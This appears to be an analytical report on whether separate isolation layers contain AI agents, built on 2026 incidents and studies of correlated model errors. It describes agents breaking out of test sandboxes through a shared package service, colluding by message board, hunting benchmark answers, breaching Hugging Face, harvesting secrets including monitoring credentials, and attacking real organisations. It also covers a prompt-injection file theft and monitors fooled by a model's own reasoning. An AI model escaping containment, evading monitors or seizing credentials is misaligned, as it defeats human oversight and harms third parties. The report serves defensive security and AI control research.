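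Independent layers have the best record against the isolation flaws. User namespaces stopped the 2019 runc attack, running runc without privileges stopped another in 2025, and a guest kernel stopped the Linux flaw in Red Hat's test. But the protection often depended on a non-default setting. Layers did little against CrowdStrike's update, because the faulty program was a layer of defence and had the privileges to crash the machine it protected.

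These cases can't reliably tell us how often a shared flaw leads to a widespread disaster. They are well known because they were serious, and nobody keeps a comparable list of flaws that caused no harm. Slammer and Nimda show that attackers can use a shared flaw to carry out a mass breach. The known damage from Heartbleed and Log4Shell is modest, perhaps partly because few victims could detect an attack.

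For a laboratory with a dangerous model, the number of known breaches matters less than whether it can install a fix before an attacker or its own model uses the flaw. The most popular websites took up to two days to repair Heartbleed. That would have been fast enough for the Linux kernel flaw if attackers did not start using it until around 1 May. But the first recorded Heartbleed attack came within a day of the announcement, and scanning for Log4Shell began within two hours.

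## Whether the layers around AI systems are independent in practice

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and evaluators disclosed that agents under test had reached real organisations' computers. Most of the agents got out because supposedly separate barriers shared something, such as a service or a credential, or because somebody had left a connection open. These agents didn't need a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor.

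### The barriers around OpenAI's agents

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, which in July was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own container, behind separate network controls that gave it no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted inside its research environment. Unlike the containers, Artifactory could reach the internet.

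Many sandboxes shared a credential that let them store files on the service as well as fetch them. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, which required no security flaw. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, were involved between 7 and 13 July.

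The table follows each barrier through OpenAI's timeline.

| Intended barrier | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Agents exchanged messages through the package service from May |
| No internet access | Agents got out through the package service on 26 May and again on 8 July |
| Limited rights on the package service | Agents became administrators on 26 June. OpenAI's repairs then kept them from doing so again until 13 July |
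| Sandbox around each agent | Two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox on 9 July |
| Machine running the package service | Agents took control of it on 19 July |

One of the agents that took over a virtual machine on 9 July then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The two barriers were independent to the extent that defeating the first didn't defeat the second. But the agent could still reach the package service and used flaws in it to get out. Other agents had already reached the internet through the service a day earlier, before the first recorded takeover of a virtual machine, so a stronger sandbox probably wouldn't have kept them in.

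A different package service might not have helped much either. Between 26 June and 13 July, agents exploited at least four separate flaws in Artifactory, and they would presumably have searched a rival product just as hard. The service had too much access for something every sandbox could reach.

Artifactory is also a shared component, though it isn't part of the isolation stack. Other companies host it themselves, so they had some of the same flaws. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that the company released a fix for every customer, and that OpenAI was fully patched less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog concludes that the speed of repair is now the most important factor in security. OpenAI's timeline is less encouraging, because agents had been misusing the service since May, and after OpenAI repaired it in early July, the agents found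 another way out within about a day of the tests resuming.

### What the alerts led to

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that some agents had reached the internet.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had become administrators of the service the day before, and they kept that access for another week.

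The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked the service offline. This time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a full takeover. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new work and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response didn't realise the message board existed or how much communication between agents mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt service.

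The monitoring worked better than the response to it. Staff had seen both the messages and the internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who decided to resume testing didn't have all the information, and more sensors wouldn't have fixed that.

### How the breach reached Hugging Face

The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions.

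On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code on 41 of its production servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

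Much of the damage inside Hugging Face also came from agents using credentials they had taken. One agent took a temporary credential from a server and tried to read the cluster's stored secrets with it, but the credential's permissions were too narrow. Another found a credential on a different server that gave it a way into the company's cluster management tool. Agents also stole a key to Hugging Face's private network and used it to connect an outside machine, which got them past the network controls protecting the source code. The same key helped them with the login system, which was nominally a separate barrier.

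That outside machine was a container on Modal, a cloud platform. A Modal customer had put an application online that ran anyone's code without requiring a login, and the agents used it as a base to attack Hugging Face. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way" and that no other customer's work was affected. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since it describes agents taking control only inside the customer's own container.

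Modal's sandboxing held, but neither company mentions any attempt to break it, so this is weak evidence that it is hard to break. The agents already had the internet-connected computer they needed. Modal now advises customers to require a login for anything they put online and to restrict its outbound traffic.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July.

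### A kernel flaw and 956 secrets

The Linux kernel failed in this incident on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Agents noticed that the machine running the package service had a publicly known kernel flaw. They used the flaw to escape the service's container and take control of the machine, then gained administrator access to the Kubernetes cluster. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the Hugging Face breach.

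A second kernel between the service and its host would probably have stopped this step, because the service ran in an ordinary container. Installing a fix in time would also have stopped it. But the agents had already done serious damage without the kernel flaw. According to OpenAI's timeline, they used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's central store more than an hour before they took over the machine. The secrets included master keys for the package service and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with those sensors, but storing the sensors' credentials alongside the keys to the systems they monitored made detection less independent of prevention than it should have been.

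The package service also connected otherwise unrelated tests. In another run that day, agents using a different experimental model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access without finding a new flaw. Agents had also tampered with a copy of a trusted container image that the service kept for starting test machines. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had used the altered copy, but a sandbox can't be independent of the service that supplies its software.

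OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The agents took over the host machine almost four hours later, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

### Barriers that worked and still let data out

Anthropic has described a case in which every part of the sandbox worked as intended, but a user's files could still be stolen. Cowork, its agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, and a proxy lets traffic out only to approved addresses. These include Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

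A different hypervisor would not have helped, since nothing escaped from the virtual machine. Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy that accepts only the credential issued to that virtual machine. The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a genuine Cowork request from any other. An agent that took over the guest kernel could therefore presumably switch the new proxy off, so the fix is not fully independent of the guest.

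Red Hat's comparison of sandboxes has a similar weakness. It found that only OpenShell and a Kata microVM together stopped both a data leak and a kernel attack. The test was well controlled for a vendor's demonstration. All three setups used the same agent, model and container image. For the data leak, the testers assumed that a malicious instruction had already fooled the model, and ran the command themselves. For the kernel attack, they started a fresh container on the same machine and checked whether the damage had spread to it. With OpenShell alone, the damage had spread even though all of OpenShell's protections were on.

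But Red Hat tried the two attacks separately, so it didn't test whether one could enable the other. In the combined setup, OpenShell ran inside the microVM, so it depended on the same guest kernel as the agent. An attacker with a working exploit for that kernel might disable OpenShell's proxy and then send the secrets out, because Kata doesn't filter network traffic. The microVM would still protect the host, so the combination protects the host better than it protects the agent's data. Running the proxy outside the microVM would remove much of that difference.

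Two layers can also depend on the same person. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The user and the model should each have been able to catch this, but the model's defences rely on what the user wants, so deceiving the user got past both. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

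### One evaluator and three laboratories

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations from test environments run by an outside company, Irregular. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The practice network was supposed to be sealed but had an open internet connection, so Claude didn't have to escape from anything. It got into the real systems by basic means such as weak passwords.

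On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also attacked a real website from an Irregular environment. In both companies' accounts, an imaginary target happened to share its name with a real site, so this may have been the same exercise. Meta disclosed a similar incident a day later. A senator's letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) says Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another organisation's systems because Irregular hadn't blocked internet access. Cyber Daily reported that Irregular described the cause as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also identifies Irregular as the operator in all three cases.

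This is the clearest common-cause failure across AI laboratories so far, and it came from a shared supplier. The outcome would have been the same if the three laboratories had run different kernels and hypervisors in their own data centres. Fewer laboratories would have been affected if they had used different evaluators, or if any of the four companies had made a simple check of the network connection before each test.

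Anthropic's first search missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, so Irregular's environments had been open to the internet on at least some occasions for about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

The mistaken belief about the network that left the connection open also weakened a second layer, the model's own judgement. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude had a reason to treat the real companies it came across as part of the simulation.

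That explanation is incomplete. Anthropic later concluded that its models had leaned towards believing in the simulation despite strong evidence against it. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

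The same belief that the targets were simulated could have defeated a third layer. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to the same conclusion. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that relies on the model's description of events can repeat the model's mistakes, so operators also need one that checks where the network traffic actually goes.

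Anthropic has since said that it relied too heavily on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes a review of recent tests inside the company's own sandboxes. The review found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach something outside, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these mistakes led to a breach of systems outside the sandbox.

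### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

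The agents ran in virtual machines, and AISI reports that none tried to break out. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outbound traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests themselves.

Separate sandboxes didn't keep AISI's agents apart either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, many of them connected. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to OpenAI, its model reused a GitHub credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. A different choice of sandbox could not have prevented this, because the credential passed between the models over the open internet.

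In a smaller case, the startup Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached GitHub during a test that should have had no outside access, and searched the test's public files for solutions. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports disagreement over how far the model's behaviour or the configuration was to blame, but the connection was open in either case.

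### Which failures a different kernel would have prevented

The table sorts the main failures by cause. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened if the kernel, hypervisor or container runtime had been different and nothing else had changed.

| Failure | Main cause | Would different isolation software have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages | Shared credential and service | No |
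| They reached the internet | Shared supporting service | No |
| Tests continued after 27 June and resumed on 7 July | Human response | No |
| Agents took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes | Not explained | Possibly, but others were already online |
| Agents spread through Hugging Face | Credentials and flaws in its own software | Mostly not |
| Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets | Shared credentials | No |
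| Agents took over the package service's host | Shared kernel with a known flaw | Probably |
| Files left Cowork through an approved address | Configuration | No |
| Models attacked real sites from Irregular's tests | Configuration by a shared supplier | No |
| AISI's agents acted against real people | Configuration, chosen deliberately | No |

A different kernel would clearly have helped in only one of the ten cases. This doesn't establish a rate of one in ten, because seven of the cases come from a single incident and companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic's review of its own sandboxes is better evidence because it covered many ordinary tests. It also found configuration mistakes but no broken sandbox boundary, though it relied on automated monitors, which can miss things.

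None of the real incidents in the table involved a known failure of a hypervisor, and none involved gVisor. If every AI developer had switched to a different sandbox product in June 2026, much the same incidents would probably have happened that summer. When OpenAI repaired its research environment, removing the package service did more to close the route the agents had used than moving to microVMs did.

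These incidents can't show how well kernels and hypervisors would hold up if the other routes were closed, because agents had little reason to attack the isolation software when they could use a package service or an open connection instead. When they did attack it, on 9 and 19 July, they succeeded. This fits Birman and Schneider's warning that attackers would turn to flaws in the software once administrators had fixed the configuration. Anthropic appears to expect the same. It has moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and is having unreleased models try to break out of its virtual machines so it can repair the weaknesses they find.

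## Whether AI changes the value of diversity

Much of the case for diversity assumes that finding a serious flaw takes skilled people a long time. Cowan estimated in 2003 that defeating two different systems takes about twice the effort of defeating one. In a later model by Geer and colleagues, attackers ignored Macs because attacking them was unprofitable. AI models now find flaws cheaply, for both attackers and defenders. AI models also write software, which could make alternatives to gVisor or Firecracker cheaper to produce.

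### Rare software and cheap searches

Suppose criminals develop an attack only if they expect it to earn more than it costs. If AI cuts the cost to a tenth, a product with a tenth as many users becomes worth attacking. Rare software then loses any safety that came from its rarity, but keeps any that came from good design. Rarity never gave much protection against a model trying to leave its sandbox, because the model attacks whatever software surrounds it.

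The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how cheap some of this work has become. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's earlier simulated company network, which was small and weakly defended, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for much longer.

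*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, as was one of Windows' own protections. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Automated software protected individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.

This evidence bears only indirectly on isolation software, because Zero Energy ran Windows, which is common, and a company network exposes far more code than a hypervisor does. Still, the models had to do original security research to get in, and at $168 a run, having to attack a second product would deter few attackers. The Trail of Bits test that Schneier quotes is more direct evidence. In August, Dinaburg (2026) reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an OpenAI model had escaped from a standard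 virtual machine in that test.

Zero Energy is also evidence against relying on layers of protection that nobody monitors. The network's several kinds of protection didn't stop either Astra model. But even the fastest run took more than five hours, long enough for a response team to act if it had noticed.

The difficulty of the target still matters. Irregular, the company whose test environments were open to the internet in the summer's incidents, also measures how well models attack real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". This supports the case for hardening a few components, because it suggests that enough hardening still stops a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, at least for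 now.

### One model against several stacks

In the ten-operator example, giving every operator a separate stack raised the chance of at least one breach to 40%, but only if attackers could study all ten stacks. Easier searching for flaws makes that assumption more realistic and probably also raises the chance that any given stack fails. The table shows how much a second stack helps as that chance rises, assuming five operators use each stack and the two stacks fail independently.

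| Yearly chance that each stack fails | All ten operators fall, one stack | All ten fall, two stacks | At least one falls, two stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |

If each stack has an independent 5% chance of failing, adding a second makes total failure 20 times less likely. At 30%, it makes total failure only about three times less likely, but it lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of fewer than five. Diversity therefore still helps prevent a mass breach as AI attackers improve. But at 30%, a laboratory with two stacks would have a more than even chance of at least one escape, which matters if it fears even a single one. A second stack cuts the risk of total failure by the largest factor when both stacks are already strong, so hardening also makes diversity more effective in relative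 terms.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend when the same model attacks both stacks. Even if two hypervisors share no code, a new model that can beat either one could be the common cause of both being compromised in the same month. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability comes close to describing this situation. OpenAI says a model can reach it either by developing working zero-day attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold, but Zero Energy was one simulated network, so it is better evidence for the second ability than for the first.

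How much a new model raises the chance that different stacks fail together depends on why its attacks succeed. If the model's general ability decides the outcome, stacks of similar strength will fall at about the same time, but they keep much of their independence if success depends more on whether a particular product happens to contain a flaw the model can find. Ability seems to explain the results on Zero Energy, where the older model always failed and the newer ones always succeeded, though those were repeated attacks on one target. Irregular's success rates, averaged over many challenges, are well above 0% and well below 100%, so the particular target probably matters too.

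### More flaws found than fixed

Defenders can run the same searches, and so far most of the visible effect of AI has been a surge in reported flaws. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 in the public catalogue of software flaws by 13 November. A second tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority" of what the firm is seeing to AI. No single company accounts for many of the reported flaws, and VulnCheck credits Anthropic, which has a large programme for finding them, with only 442.

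Most of the newly reported flaws presumably existed already, so a longer list doesn't mean that software has become worse. Maintainers can now repair these flaws, and when they repair a widely shared component, every user of that component benefits. The increase in discoveries therefore favours concentration.

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the figure for flaws discovered with AI was about 1% in July, and that a VulnCheck researcher concluded AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But with twice as many flaws recorded, the same share means twice as many exploited. At 1.4%, the 2026 total implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with about 670 for 2025.

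Google's figures are less reassuring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Google's totals are less than a fifth of those implied by VulnCheck's percentage, so the two organisations evidently define exploitation differently.

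Google attributes the increase mainly to flaws that already had a patch. Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to quickly turn published fixes into attacks. An operator with two isolation stacks has two streams of fixes to install before that happens, instead of one. Google's finding therefore supports using a single stack if the operator patches quickly. Operators who patch slowly will need another barrier while they catch up.

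Many flaws have no fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reports VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, or about 22 awaiting a fix for each one fixed. The true gap may be smaller, since some reports could be mistaken and some fixes may not have reached the list, but fixing flaws is now slower than finding them.

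| Evidence from 2026 | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws more than doubled | Concentration | One repair protects every user of a shared component |
| Attackers exploited about 1.4% of flaws, as before | Concentration, weakly | Exploitation hasn't outpaced discovery |
| Exploited flaws rose, mostly ones with patches | Concentration if operators patch quickly, layers if they don't | Each extra product brings more fixes to install |
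| 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported | Layers | Known flaws stay open, so something else has to hold |
| GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy for a median of $168 | Layers with live monitoring | The protections failed, but slowly enough for someone to respond |

The backlog also gives some support to diversity, because an operator with two stacks can move its riskiest work off the one that is waiting for a fix. But if maintainers' time limits repairs, five hypervisors will need more of it than one. All these figures cover software in general, and nobody has published a comparable count for gVisor, KVM or Firecracker, whose maintainers may repair flaws much faster than the average open-source volunteer.

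### Alternatives that AI writes

Coding agents reduce the cost of a second implementation, which weakens the objection by advocates of concentration that it is too expensive. Researchers have begun to test whether programs written by these agents fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

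Using different programming languages hardly reduced shared failures. In each of Python, Rust and Pascal, several programs failed together on 419 inputs. There were only 429 such inputs altogether, so at least 399 of them must have caused several programs to fail in all three languages. The main cause was a geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle can be much larger than the smallest one that covers them.

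When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times, so most of the apparent gain came from outvoting that one program. None of the admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed, so choosing one of them would have beaten the average vote, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

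*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering twelve models, five languages and 224 programming problems. The average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Groups of five programs that voted did so 91% of the time, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

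The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On these inputs, about 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. This is a concern for isolation software because attackers look for edge cases.

These experiments used short programs with exact specifications, whereas gVisor has to imitate Linux, which is far larger and less precisely specified. AI has made a second implementation easier to write, but not much easier to trust. An AI-written implementation might repeat mistakes from Linux or gVisor, whose source code is public and could easily be in the model's training data. Like any new implementation, it would also lack a record against real attackers.

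Machine-checked proofs avoid part of this problem. A proof checker applies fixed rules to each step, so it rejects invalid steps even if the model that wrote the proof makes the same mistakes as other models. If AI makes such proofs easier to produce, a small verified kernel like seL4 becomes a more realistic foundation, which favours concentrating on one stack. The specification and the assumptions about hardware could still be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar point about teams of different models. They can catch one another's errors in implementing a specification, but their errors won't be independent if the specification itself is wrong.

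### How often models make the same mistake

AI becomes a shared component if related models write the isolation software, review it and monitor the agents inside it. The obvious precaution is to choose models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how different those models are.

The study compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It excluded right answers because any two good models would look alike if those counted as agreement. The study also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the errors with human ratings.

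| Test | Same wrong answer when both erred | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models, first leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, second leaderboard | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for both factors. Company and architecture labels could still miss close similarities. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

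Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the same problem with a new measure of similarity, called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and perfect agreement, the score is 0.5. A score of zero means they are no more alike than independent models. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

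Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's answers as right 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

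They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more capable models. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The measurements cover only multiple-choice questions and don't establish what makes the models similar.

Later work mostly points the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though some of that gap simply reflects weaker models having a vote.
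- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. An unpredictable event surprises every forecaster, so part of that correlation would remain even if the models had nothing in common.
- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting companies or model families may overstate how much diversity a system has.

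Nogueira and colleagues found a partial exception. In their coding tests, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, perhaps because they avoided the simple errors that weak models share. The two 2025 studies found the opposite for multiple-choice questions. Code is closer to isolation software than exam questions are, but Nogueira and colleagues tested fairly small or old models, so it is unclear which trend would hold for today's best ones.

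### AI writers, reviewers and monitors

Copies of one model add very little as independent checks. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The figure fits a standard formula. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

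The paper measured ρ at about 0.68 for agents on the same model. At that level of correlation, ten agents are worth 1.4 independent ones, and no number of agents can be worth more than about 1.5. If ten monitors watching a sandbox made errors that were as strongly correlated, most of them would add cost but little protection.

Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers tends to mark a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A model reviewing sandbox code could approve flawed code for the same reason. Monitors may share mistakes too, but the monitor that would have missed the worst of Anthropic's evaluation incidents had read the agent's own account of its actions. That case therefore doesn't show how often unrelated monitors would miss the same thing.

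An AI monitor can still be a useful second layer around a hypervisor, but it is less useful when closely related models write the hypervisor's code, review it and power the monitor. An operator could keep at least one barrier that doesn't depend on those models, such as a fixed rule about where network traffic may go. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also warns against assuming that models differ because their vendors do, and recommends measuring their overlap again whenever a model changes.

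Most of what these studies imply for isolation software is still inference:

| Question | What researchers have measured | What they haven't measured |
|---|---|---|
| Does cheap searching remove the protection of rarity? | The cost of attacking one hardened Windows network | The cost of escaping from common and rare sandboxes |
| Does one model make separate stacks fail together? | Success rates on various real systems | Whether different hypervisors fall to the same model at about the same time |
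| Do AI-written alternatives share flaws? | Joint failures in short programs | Joint failures in kernels or hypervisors |
| Do AI reviewers miss related models' mistakes? | Bias when models grade answers to exam questions | Missed security flaws in isolation code |
| Do AI monitors fail together? | Correlated errors in exams and forecasts | Escape attempts that several monitors miss |

An evaluator could fill the most important gap in the evidence by giving one model the same budget to attack each of gVisor, a KVM microVM and Hyper-V, and recording which it defeats and how long each takes. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether a model that defeats one tends to defeat the others. The maintainers would need to see the results first, since every success would be a working escape from software that other people rely on.
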